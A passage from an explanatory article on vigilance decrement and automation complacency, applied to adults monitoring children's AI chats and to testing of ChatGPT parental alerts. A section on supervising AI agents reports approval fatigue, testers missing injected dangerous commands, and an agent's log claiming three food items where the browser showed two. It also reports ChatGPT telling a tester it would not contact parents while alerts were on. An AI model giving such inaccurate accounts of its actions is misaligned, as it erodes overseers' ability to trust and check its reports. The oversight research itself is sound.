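Other laboratories found the same pattern. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces three curves from experiments with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from near 85% to about 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50%.

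According to the National Research Council chapter, the decline in attention is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. A 40-minute lesson is therefore long enough for a teacher to experience the full decline. A parent who reads six short exchanges in about four minutes will mostly avoid it.

How much attention declines depends on the signal. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined 37 studies and found only a small decline when the signal was static, such as a spot of light, and a larger one when it moved or changed, perhaps because people's eyes got tired. But Teichner complained that none of the available studies really met the report's original standards, partly because participants had so little practice.

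### Where chat monitoring fits

In 1979 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman proposed that discriminability (d′) declines only when items arrive quickly and people must compare each one with a remembered standard. Noticing that a tone is slightly louder than usual requires such a comparison, but hearing a tone within a burst of noise doesn't. In Parasuraman's experiment, d′ fell only when people listened for louder tones at 30 sounds a minute rather than 15. A review from the same period put the threshold rate at about one item every 2.5 seconds.

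The table applies these and other features to chats, using the earlier example of a pupil who sends one message a minute.

| What makes the decline worse | Parent following one chat live | Teacher following 30 pupils' messages | Adult reading a transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items arrive quickly | No, one exchange a minute | Yes, one message every two seconds | Reader sets the pace |
| Each item needs comparing with memory | Only for gradual harms | Only for gradual harms | Reader can scroll back |
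| The signal is brief | No, text stays for a while | Sometimes, if the screen scrolls fast | No |
| Items arrive at irregular times | Yes | Yes | No |

Irregular timing matters because people can't rest between items if they don't know when the next one is coming. A parent watching a single chat has an easier task than a radar observer on most of the other features. The teacher's task is closer to the laboratory tasks that produce the largest declines.

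However, d′ also declines outside the fast, memory-dependent tasks specified by Parasuraman's rule. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues that covered 138 conditions from 42 studies. It compared d′ at the start and end of each watch and scaled the difference by the random variation in the data. d′ fell in the vast majority of conditions, with an average effect of 0.73 and a median of 0.55.

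The influence of speed also depended on the material. When people could judge letters or numbers without remembering a standard, the predicted effect rose from near zero in slow streams to about 0.5 in the fastest. When they had to remember a standard, a faster stream made the effect slightly smaller. An explicit threat in a chat is like the first case, because the reader can recognise it without earlier messages. Growing possessiveness in a chatbot character is more like the second, so chat speed may matter less there than Parasuraman's rule implies.

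### Why people detect less

A teacher who flags fewer harmful messages after half an hour may have become worse at telling harmful messages from harmless ones (a lower d′), started to need stronger evidence before flagging (a higher criterion), or stopped taking in the text for a while (a lapse).

A falling hit rate can't show whether d′ fell or the criterion rose, since either should reduce hits. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that a lower d′ should also produce more false alarms, while a higher criterion should produce fewer. But people in vigilance experiments often raise almost no false alarms to begin with, so the false-alarm rate has little room to fall and a stricter criterion looks like a loss of d′.

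Lapses also distort the calculation. If the invented teacher, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, fails to take in a quarter of the messages and flags none of those, the hit rate falls to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 3.75%. The calculated d′ falls from 2.5 to 2.0 and c rises from 0.4 to 0.8, although the teacher judges the messages they do read exactly as before.

Researchers can separate the three mechanisms by varying how obvious the signals are. People with a stricter criterion miss faint signals but still catch obvious ones, while people whose attention has lapsed miss both. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, used this method with 99 young adults and found a stricter criterion, a lower d′ and more frequent lapses as the watch went on.

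Later analyses cast doubt on the loss of d′. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* applied the method to data from 553 people doing a different task. Klein and Feltmate report that this analysis found evidence of lapses instead of the apparent loss of d′. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* found decisive evidence for a stricter criterion and more lapses, and against a loss of d′.

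Klein and Feltmate describe a 2016 study by Thomson and colleagues with a similar result. People watched for the names of four-legged animals, and for one group, the other words included some animals without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets. Across all the words, d′ seemed to fall over time. But when the researchers compared the targets with only these similar words, d′ held steady and only the criterion rose.

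So the 0.73 from the meta-analysis probably overstates how much ability people lose, though Klein and Feltmate think the loss shouldn't be dismissed altogether. The shift to a stricter criterion is better established. It happens partly because people start out expecting too many signals and adjust as they learn how rare signals are. This explanation fitted the results of 30 published studies.

Lapses may be the most dangerous of the three for someone monitoring chats, because a parent who has stopped taking in the words can miss even "I want to die tonight", which a parent with a strict criterion will still act on.

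### Overload or boredom

Psychologists disagree about why attention fails. Some attribute it to overload, because constant watching uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. Others attribute it to boredom, because the task is so monotonous that people disengage. If overload is the cause, a teacher needs rest, but if it is boredom, a change of task might work just as well.

In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) had 266 students watch a screen for ovals that appeared slightly further than usual from its centre. After about two minutes, one group rested while a countdown showed the time left, another switched to watching for a letter, and the third carried on with the ovals. After about two more minutes, everyone did the oval task again. The researchers used A′, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to measure how well students told the target ovals from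 the others.

| Activity in the middle | A′ before | A′ after | Slowing of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.915 | 0.931 | 18 milliseconds |
| Letter task | 0.910 | 0.886 | 33 milliseconds |
| Same task, no break | 0.908 | 0.883 | 70 milliseconds |

Rest improved A′, while switching to the letter task was hardly better than carrying on. The change in A′ differed by 0.041 between the rest and no-break groups, roughly half a standard deviation of the students' starting scores. Helton and Russell consider this evidence for overload, since watching a countdown is hardly more stimulating than looking for letters. A second experiment with 521 students again found that rest was best and continuous work worst.

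Later simulations by McCarley and colleagues weaken this evidence, because they showed that A′ can fall when only the criterion has changed. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* also interprets its own results as evidence against the overload account and for changed expectations and mindlessness. Klein and Feltmate expect no single explanation to cover every case. That seems right for monitoring chats, because a teacher watching 30 chats has too much to read, while a parent watching one child do fractions has almost nothing to do.

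### Whether readers tire in the same way

Reading a chat requires understanding words, but most vigilance experiments use lights, tones or shapes. Experiments with numbers or words give much less consistent results. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* (Gyles, Yamani and McCarley) describes work from 1984 in which people looked for particular pairs of digits. Detection fell over time when the rule was simple but rose when it was more complicated. Other researchers failed to reproduce the rise.

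Gyles and colleagues then ran their own test, in which 180 people played a cybersecurity officer for 12 minutes. Every 1.5 seconds the screen showed four three-digit numbers, and participants pressed a key if the numbers, taken together, looked high enough to suggest an attack. One display in five represented an attack.

Neither hits nor false alarms changed noticeably between the first four minutes and the last four. Using a model, the researchers estimated that lapses rose from 5% to 7% of displays, but that people also got better at averaging the numbers, which partly made up for the lapses. Over an evening, a parent might similarly get better at understanding a child's jokes while paying less steady attention. Still, 12 minutes is short, and attacks were far more common than harmful messages would be in a chat.

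Judging news articles is closer to judging chats. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked people whether short news texts were real or fake and whether a person or an AI had written them. Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 judgements and fell after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake". The researchers attribute this to fatigue.

This is weak evidence for a limit of 30. It comes from a rolling average with no reported statistical test, and three quarters of the participants judged 22 texts or fewer, so the later part of the curve comes from a minority who chose to continue. The published counts are also inconsistent. The paper reports 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, or about two each, but also reports that everyone made at least five. If the drift towards "fake" is real, tired readers might flag too many chats, whereas people in the clock test reported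 too few signals.

None of these experiments had parents or teachers watch chats. The best guess is that attention to a live chat also lapses more often as time passes, but the effect could be larger or smaller than the 10% from Mackworth's clock.

### Breaks, turns and higher stakes

Breaks are the best-supported remedy. Mackworth's half-hour rest restored performance completely, and Klein and Feltmate describe a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. A teacher could manage these short interruptions more easily than a half-hour rest. Helton and Russell suggest that a break works better if people know when it will end, because otherwise they keep watching for the restart. Checking email probably doesn't count as rest, since the letter task helped so little.

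Two adults could copy Mackworth's schedule by taking turns of half an hour. This should preserve most of the benefit of rest, but these studies tested rest for individuals, so they don't show how much rotating between people would help. Rotation is also harder for chats than for a clock, because the second adult hasn't read the first half-hour and would need a note about anything odd to recognise when a later message continues it.

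High stakes may help a little. Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) told participants they would lose all $18 of their money if they made a mistake on one target, which always came near the end. Their performance declined less than when they lost small amounts for each error, especially if they had already had practice. A parent who fears for a child's life has far more at stake than $18. But the radar observers were also highly motivated, and Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Feedback on performance did reduce the decline, but parents rarely get feedback on the warnings they miss.

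### Glancing at a chat between other tasks

A parent who checks the chat every few minutes while cooking dinner is dividing their attention rather than keeping a long watch, and may be looking at the stove when the harmful message appears.

Mackworth had people watch the clock while also waiting for instructions by telephone. Their performance was lower throughout the wait, even though the only call came after an hour. The caller encouraged them to try harder, and their performance then rose sharply. Since urging people to be attentive didn't work otherwise, the interruption may have helped more than the encouragement.

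A chat message, unlike a jump of the clock, is usually still there when the parent next looks. If they check every five minutes and catch up each time, a harmful message will have been there for two and a half minutes on average when they look. But if the chat grows by 150 words a minute, each check brings 750 new words, which take just over three minutes to read. The parent would spend about 63% of the time reading, however often they checked. At 30 words a minute, the share falls to 13%, which leaves enough time to cook. A parent who can't keep up will probably read only the latest reply, and could then miss a disclosure from four minutes earlier as easily as a jump of the clock.

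A teacher has to divide attention among the chats and between the screen and the classroom. The National Research Council chapter describes one experiment in which people watched three displays, and their detection began to fall from the first signal. In other experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, but they missed signals throughout. So a teacher whose performance stays steady all lesson may have been missing messages from the start.

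People who watch several places also look most at the ones where they expect a signal. In a classroom, those would probably be the chats of pupils who have worried the teacher before. This is a reasonable use of limited time, but a first disclosure from any other pupil is likely to go unread for longer.

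## How an automatic filter changes the way people watch

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) concluded from Mackworth's research that because people can't keep watching for rare events, industrial plants need an automatic system to watch and alert an operator when something happens. But the operator probably wouldn't notice if the alarm system itself stopped working, because people don't effectively monitor a machine that has worked acceptably for a long time.

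When the automatic filter behind a chat alert misses a harmful chat, only an adult who is still reading can catch it. But adults who know about the filter may read less carefully or stop reading altogether.

### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency means checking less carefully because an automatic system is also monitoring. Suppose a mother reads her daughter's chats every Sunday. She sets up alerts, receives none, and by spring has stopped reading the chats, so she no longer catches what the filter misses.

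Automation bias means following an automatic system when it is wrong, even though better evidence is available. Suppose a father gets a self-harm alert, and his son shows him that the chat was about a novel he is reading for school. The father shows automation bias if he still books a crisis appointment because he assumes the alert must have been justified.

Psychologists also count failing to act because the system gave no warning as automation bias, so the two ideas overlap and the mother's mistake fits both. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both depend heavily on attention, since people often don't look properly at the evidence that would show the machine is wrong.

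Even experts with the evidence in front of them can show automation bias. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025), a report from the EU's data protection supervisor, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of experience. A parent who gets a ChatGPT alert doesn't get the transcript, so they have less evidence to check the alert against than the radiologists had.

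Fear of blame can add to the bias. EDPS notes that people may hesitate to overrule a system in case it turns out to be right. A teacher who dismisses an alert about a pupil takes a personal risk that they could avoid by forwarding it.

### Experiments on sharing a job with a machine

The first direct evidence that complacency harms performance came from a flight simulation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people steer by hand and manage fuel while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. Each person did four 30-minute sessions. For some, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, while for others it alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

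After about 20 minutes, people with the steady routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the changing one. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and equally well with either routine.

So people seem to become complacent only when they have something else to do. Most parents with a filter do, and that is usually why they want the filter. The experiment can't show what happens over months, when a parent might forget to look at all.

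A later experiment, *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996), used automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session, which is closer to a filter that has never visibly failed. More people caught the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. This happened both in a simple task and when people monitored a complex system alongside other work. When they monitored only the complex system, they caught early and late failures equally well. The decline in the simple task suggests that having nothing else to do doesn't always keep people alert, perhaps because their minds wander when the task is dull.

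Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among both novices and experts, and simple practice didn't remove it. They also found automation bias in both groups, whether people worked alone or in teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. A setup-screen warning that the filter isn't perfect will therefore probably achieve little.

Training that lets people experience an automatic aid's failures looks more promising. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave this training to some of the 24 people in a 2008 experiment. Those people checked the aid's advice more carefully afterwards, though some complacency remained. By analogy, a parent might learn more from reading three harmful chats that the filter missed than from a statement of its error rate.

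### Why a good filter leaves a less practised parent

Designers automate what they can and leave people to step in when the machine fails. Bainbridge argued that this gives people the hardest part of the job and takes away the practice they need for it. Skills fade without use, and people learn how a process behaves only by working with it and seeing the results. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, but someone responding to a sudden alarm can't do that. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most spending on training.

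A father who read his son's chats for a year before installing a filter knows how the boy jokes, which characters he talks to and how late he usually stays up. If the filter was there from the start, the first chat the father reads may be a frightening one, and he won't know what an ordinary one looks like. Bainbridge described a similar concern about automated plants, where operators still relied on skills they had learned from running the plants by hand, which later generations would never acquire.

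But the comparison with a plant is limited, because a parent sees the child every day with or without a filter and so keeps much of the knowledge that makes them useful. They are more likely to lose track of the child's slang and how the chatbot normally talks. The risk of losing knowledge is greater for a teacher who knows some pupils mainly through a dashboard.

Making people record their checks may not help much. Industrial plants have required operators to keep logs, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A parent could just as easily tick a weekly box saying "I have reviewed my child's chats" without noticing what was in them.

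### What the filter adds and what complacency takes away

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parent who reads every chat catches 40% of the harmful ones. The parent then adds a filter that catches 80%, and acts on every alert. If the parent keeps reading as carefully as before and catches 40% of what the filter misses, the joint hit rate is

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.88, or 88%.

If the parent relaxes and catches only 10% of what the filter misses, it is

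0.80 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.82, or 82%.

When the catch rate falls from 88% to 82%, misses rise by half, from 12% to 18%. But 82% is still more than twice what the parent caught alone.

More generally, let f be the filter's hit rate, p the parent's hit rate without a filter, and q the parent's hit rate on the chats that the filter misses. The filter and parent together beat the parent alone when

f + (1 − f) × q > p, or equivalently f > (p − q) ÷ (1 − q).

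With p at 40% and q at 10%, the filter improves detection overall if it catches more than a third of harmful chats. If the parent stops reading completely, q is 0 and the filter has to catch more than 40%. So even a filter much worse than the one in the example could improve detection overall.

But the overall figure can hide a loss, because a filter doesn't cover every kind of harm. Suppose 85 of 100 harmful chats involve self-harm, 15 involve a chatbot character that becomes possessive, and the filter detects only self-harm.

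| Who is watching | Self-harm chats caught (of 85) | Possessive-character chats caught (of 15) | Total caught (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Filter alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Filter and a parent who reads as before | 82 | 6 | 88 |
| Filter and a parent who has relaxed | 80.5 | 1.5 | 82 |

Adding the filter more than doubles the number of self-harm chats caught. But if the filter leads the parent to watch less closely, the number of possessive-character chats caught falls from 6 to between 1 and 2.

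The filter also makes harmful chats rarer among those it doesn't flag. In the earlier example of a school with 20 harmful chats in 10,000, a filter that catches 16 leaves 4, so the base rate for someone reading the unflagged chats falls from 0.2% to 0.04%. Because of the low-prevalence effect, that reader will probably miss a larger share of the harmful chats that remain, even if they don't trust the filter.

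A parent who gets no alerts for months tends to assume the child is safe, and the lack of alerts is real evidence of that. Suppose one child in ten will have a single self-harm chat this year, and the filter would catch 80% of those chats. After a year without an alert, the chance that a particular child had one is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.90), or about 2%, down from 10%, so the parent is right to worry less about self-harm.

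But the parent learns nothing about possessive characters from the same silence if the filter doesn't look for them, and nothing at all if the child has moved to another app or the alerts go to an email address nobody checks. The parent can't tell these cases from a year in which nothing went wrong. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, but a broken chat filter just sends no alerts.

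### How people supervise AI agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks, such as writing software or ordering food online. Many agents ask for permission before certain steps, so their makers have records of how people supervise them.

Users approve 97% of permission requests from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably safe, so this rate alone proves little. For a better test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying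 close attention to what they approve.

The testers had less reason to be careful than a parent would. They weren't working on their own projects and didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. But the task resembles reading a child's chats because one dangerous item appeared without warning among many harmless ones.

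The study's testers would also have added little to an automatic check. Anthropic's check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands and missed 116. The testers refused only 6 of those 116, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands the check blocked. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, up from 89.0% for the check alone. The testers weren't relying on the check, so complacency can't explain why they did so badly on the commands it missed. Presumably some commands are hard for both people and automatic checks to catch. If the same is true of chats, even a fully alert parent will catch a smaller share of the filter's misses than of harmful chats in general, and the 88% in the worked example is too optimistic.

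People seem to examine some decisions more closely than others. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Plans may be wrong more often, or depend more on taste. But a plan also describes the work as a whole, and users probably have an opinion about how that work should be done.

Even people who try to check an agent's work miss errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use an agent that operates a web browser. Ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong result. In another task, one participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a food order, although the browser showed only two.

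The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with another 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason to be wary of well-organised summaries, because a parent who reads a weekly digest of a child's chats may feel better informed without noticing any more harm.

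A passed test can reassure people much as a silent filter does. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent. Sometimes its code was correct, sometimes it visibly failed an automatic test, and sometimes it contained a defect that the test didn't catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

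### Whether it is sensible to relax

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki have argued that "complacent" is often the wrong word for someone who misses a machine's failure, because even an ideal monitor has to divide their attention and will miss some failures. Calling the person complacent would require evidence that they checked less often than the machine's reliability justified.

By this standard, a parent with a good filter has a strong reason to read less. In the worked example, reading every chat catches 40 of every 100 harmful chats without a filter but only 8 more with one, so an hour of reading is a fifth as useful. The parent may do more good by spending that hour with the child.

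Experienced users of AI agents seem to shift their attention too. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's interpretation is that they have stopped approving each step and now step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though the figures don't measure how many problems they failed to notice.

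People don't always check less on purpose. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular AI users, who described checking less when the stakes were low or the system had repeatedly done well. One knew they were skipping checks and called it a problem of discipline. Another said they might not realise they were doing it when they were busy. Several noticed only after a visible failure, such as a citation to a nonexistent article.

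The flight simulation results are also hard to explain entirely as good use of limited attention. Some of the people with steady automation had a system whose reliability stayed low throughout, so they had good reason to keep checking.

When a filter screens for self-harm, a parent can sensibly spend less time looking for it and use some of the time saved to look for harms the filter doesn't cover. To do this, the parent has to know what the filter covers and roughly how well it works.

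People may also watch less closely because they believe somebody else is watching. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by psychologists and legal scholars, describes strong evidence that people are more willing to accept an AI system if a human is involved, and warns that this can create unwarranted trust. A parent might stop reading the conversations because the school has a dashboard, while the teacher assumes the parent gets alerts.

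### When a person improves on the machine

A review of 106 experiments, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In-Mind gives the example of an imaginary AI that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, working with doctors who get 80% right. To improve on the AI, the doctors have to recognise which of its diagnoses are wrong. But people with an AI may still do slightly better than people without one, and that comparison matters more for a parent who would otherwise be checking alone.

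People can sometimes tell when a machine is wrong. In a study that In-Mind cites as a promising example, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) examined a hotline where workers decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The workers were less likely to follow an algorithm's risk score when it was miscalculated, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They had both the report and the score, so they could notice when the two didn't match.

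Dividing the work differently can also help. Sterz and colleagues describe a system that produces a set of possible answers, with a guaranteed minimum chance that the set includes the right one. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it. Otherwise, a person chooses. On some tasks, accuracy was higher when people could choose only from the set. A filter might similarly send a parent the messages that could be either a joke or a threat, since the parent can ask the child which it was.

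### What keeps people checking

People stayed alert in the flight simulation when the automation's reliability varied, but making a chat filter worse on purpose would let more harmful content through. Bainbridge also thought making computers fail more often would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting them.

A better option may be to hand the job back to the person from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that people monitored automation better after temporarily doing the task themselves, whether the timing followed a model or depended on their performance. A parent could read chats for one week a month as if there were no filter. This would also give the parent some practice and show them what the child's ordinary chats look like.

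Accountability can also help. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held some people accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions, and both groups showed less automation bias. At home, nobody checks whether a parent has read the chats. A school could require teachers to explain why they dismissed an alert, which would at least make them look at it. But if teachers have to explain only the alerts they dismiss, the easiest response is to forward every alert to the parents.

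## What alerts to parents and schools have caught and missed

Parents who read fewer chats because they have alerts switched on are relying on those alerts to arrive. Testers have checked ChatGPT's alerts by posing as teenagers in crisis and watching the parent's inbox. For the monitoring software that schools use, the best evidence is school districts' records, which show how staff judged the alerts they received.

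### How the companies' alerts work

A ChatGPT alert reaches a parent in four steps:

1. The parent and the teenager link their accounts. Either can send the invitation, but the other has to accept it.
2. An automatic system flags a conversation.
3. Trained reviewers look at what the system flagged and decide whether the concern is serious.
4. OpenAI sends the parent a notice that names the type of concern but leaves out the transcript.

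OpenAI lets each teenager link to only one parent, so a second parent depends on the first to pass on any alerts. The teenager can also unlink the accounts at any time. OpenAI then tells the parent, but sends no more safety alerts.

OpenAI alerts parents if reviewers find a serious self-harm concern or signs of disordered eating, or if it deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about violence. It apparently doesn't alert them if a teenager talks about hurting somebody but keeps the account.

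Alerts to parents may list sources of help. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment based on tests between July and September 2026, quotes an alert that a recent prompt from the child might be related to suicide or self-harm. The alert didn't give the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell from it whether the danger was from last night or last week.

OpenAI warns that its alerts "are not real-time monitoring". But its head of youth and families, Lauren Jonas, says in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt and that full-time employees review everything the system flags.

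Meta introduced similar alerts in July 2026 for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes a dedicated AI system that looks for references to suicide or self-harm, including subtle ones. It says people review every flagged chat before an alert goes out. The alerts began in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to offer them worldwide by the end of the year.

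Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when someone talking to its chatbot seems at imminent risk of suicide. That could help a child whose parent is asleep. The company already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in 2025. There seems to be no independent test of Meta's parent alerts.

Google had not released alerts to parents about self-harm chats by early November 2026. Schenck (2026) reports in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* finding text for them in the Google app's code, and says Gemini had no other way to report chats to parents. The text is for a banner that tells the child a parent will hear about chats related to self-harm. Schenck wonders whether the banner might stop teenagers from mentioning self-harm. Brooks (2026) announced Google's newest tool for families on 1 December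 in *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier*. The tool helps parents adjust settings and understand screen time.

### Tests of ChatGPT's alerts

Common Sense Media created more than a dozen teen ChatGPT accounts with no chat history and linked each one to a parent account before any conversation began. The testers posed as four teenagers with problems of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, restrictive eating and purging. Their conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and every one included explicit disclosures. None of the parent accounts received an alert.

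The testers also ran a long series of mental health prompts through each of two other linked accounts, both registered to 13-year-olds. They ran one series before ChatGPT for Teens launched on 18 August and the other afterwards. Psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline.

| Test | Prompts | Prompts that called for a crisis resource | Alerts | Delay |
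|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account tested before the launch | 990 | 541 | 2 | 3 hours and 3 days |
| Account tested after the launch | 450 | 251 | 2 | Within the hour |

The test produced two alerts from 541 prompts, but it didn't measure what share of crises ChatGPT missed. A prompt is a single message, and one conversation can contain dozens. A parent needs only one alert about a bad evening, so these counts don't show that ChatGPT missed 99.6% of the crises.

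The psychiatrists judged whether the chatbot's reply should direct the teenager to help, not whether to alert a parent. Their prompts also covered conditions such as psychosis and substance use, for which OpenAI doesn't promise parents an alert. It does offer alerts for eating disorders, but these didn't start until 10 September, too late for the 990-prompt series.

Each series also came from a single account. If the system holds back further alerts about the same problem after the first, one early alert would explain a long silence afterwards. The two alerts after the launch fit this explanation, since neither was repeated when the testers kept raising the same subjects. Holding back alerts would be a questionable choice, because a parent might think the crisis had passed, but it wouldn't be a failure of detection.

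The later account did rather well if alerts are counted by subject. It produced one alert about suicide and self-harm and another about disordered eating, each within an hour of testing on that subject.

The dozen or so new accounts come closer to giving a miss rate per conversation, because each conversation contained something that a parent would clearly want to know. But when OpenAI reviewed a draft of the assessment, it told Common Sense Media that parents can't receive alerts until accounts have been linked for about three hours, which could explain the missing alerts. The testers found that some of their accounts had been linked for less time than that and others for longer. They stood by their conclusions but didn't publish how many accounts were in each group.

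If 13 accounts were eligible for alerts and none produced one, the true alert rate for such conversations is probably below about 21%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one alert in at least 95% of such tests. If only four were eligible, the rate could be as high as about 53% by the same reasoning. Half of the invented teenagers had eating disorders, so any of their conversations from before 10 September shouldn't count either.

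Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) quotes an OpenAI representative as saying that the delay occurs only once, while the company checks that it is connecting the teenager to the right adult. OpenAI also objected that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched. This is a fair point about the 990-prompt series, but it doesn't explain why accounts that had been linked for more than three hours after the launch produced no alerts about suicide.

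Common Sense Media suspects that the alerts depend on what an account has discussed over several weeks rather than on how serious a single message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework all year could disclose a suicide plan for the first time without triggering an alert. The tests don't establish this, because the accounts that produced alerts were also paid accounts, while the new ones were free, and they gave the system hundreds more prompts to react to. A better test would use identical accounts, build up weeks of ordinary homework chats on half of them and weeks of distressed chats on the rest, and then make the same disclosure on all of them.

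The alerts seem to be getting faster, though the 2026 figures cover only four of them. In a November 2025 test that Engadget describes, alerts took from 24 to more than 48 hours, and some never came. In the summer of 2026, one alert took three hours and another took three days, and two later alerts arrived within an hour. Common Sense Media also tested AI mental health apps made for teenagers, where similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

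Some children are outside the system. OpenAI didn't tell Engadget what it does, if anything, when it flags a teenager whose account isn't linked to a parent's. A teenager may also have registered as an adult. OpenAI tries to identify such users from their behaviour, but it didn't move Common Sense Media's testers to the teenage version even after they sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds and said they were 13.

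When no alert comes, a parent may still hear about the problem if the child follows the chatbot's advice to talk to a trusted adult. After the launch, ChatGPT gave testers this advice in 94% of its replies to prompts that called for a crisis resource, up from 87% before. But Common Sense Media's survey suggests that many children won't follow it. On one linked account, ChatGPT told a tester that it wouldn't contact parents, even though alerts were switched on.

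### Which harms trigger an alert

Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, tested a wider range of harms at the University of Texas. They used a child's ChatGPT account linked to a parent's inbox and covered seven categories:

| Category | Alerts to the parent |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | Sometimes, and more often than for any other category |
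| Pornography | Sometimes |
| Health advice | Sometimes |
| Violations of privacy | None |
| Fraud | None |
| Hate speech | None |
| Malware | None |

The lack of alerts in the four categories probably reflects OpenAI's policy more than a failure of detection, since the company doesn't offer parents alerts about fraud or malware. The alerts about pornography are more surprising, because OpenAI doesn't currently list it as a reason for alerting parents. A parent who expects to hear about anything dangerous may hear nothing if a child is falling for a scam or asking how to find out where a classmate lives.

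In two of the study's published examples, alerts arrived after 4 and 12 minutes, respectively. Delays in tests of the same product have thus ranged from a few minutes to three days, and a parent cannot know which to expect.

Ersoz and colleagues can't say why any particular alert didn't come. OpenAI's rules may have excluded the subject, the detector may have missed it, or the email may not have arrived. The prompts didn't come from real children, and no specialist in child development checked whether they sounded realistic. The paper doesn't give the number of sessions in each category, so it is hard to judge how much a result of zero means.

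Neither set of tests shows how often the alerts have helped a real family. Common Sense Media notes that OpenAI has not published data that would let parents or schools check how well each safety feature works. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget he wants to know how many chats the company flags and reviews each day. No public count exists of parents who found a child in danger because of a ChatGPT alert, or of parents who got a false alarm over a joke.

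### What school software flags

Schools have used monitoring software for much longer. Gaggle, one of the best-known companies, covers about six million pupils in roughly 1,500 American school districts, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025). Its software scans what pupils write on school devices and accounts, day and night, and sends a screenshot of anything suspicious to the company's reviewers, who alert the school if they think it may be serious. When the danger seems imminent, they phone the school, and if nobody answers, they may ask the police to check on the pupil.

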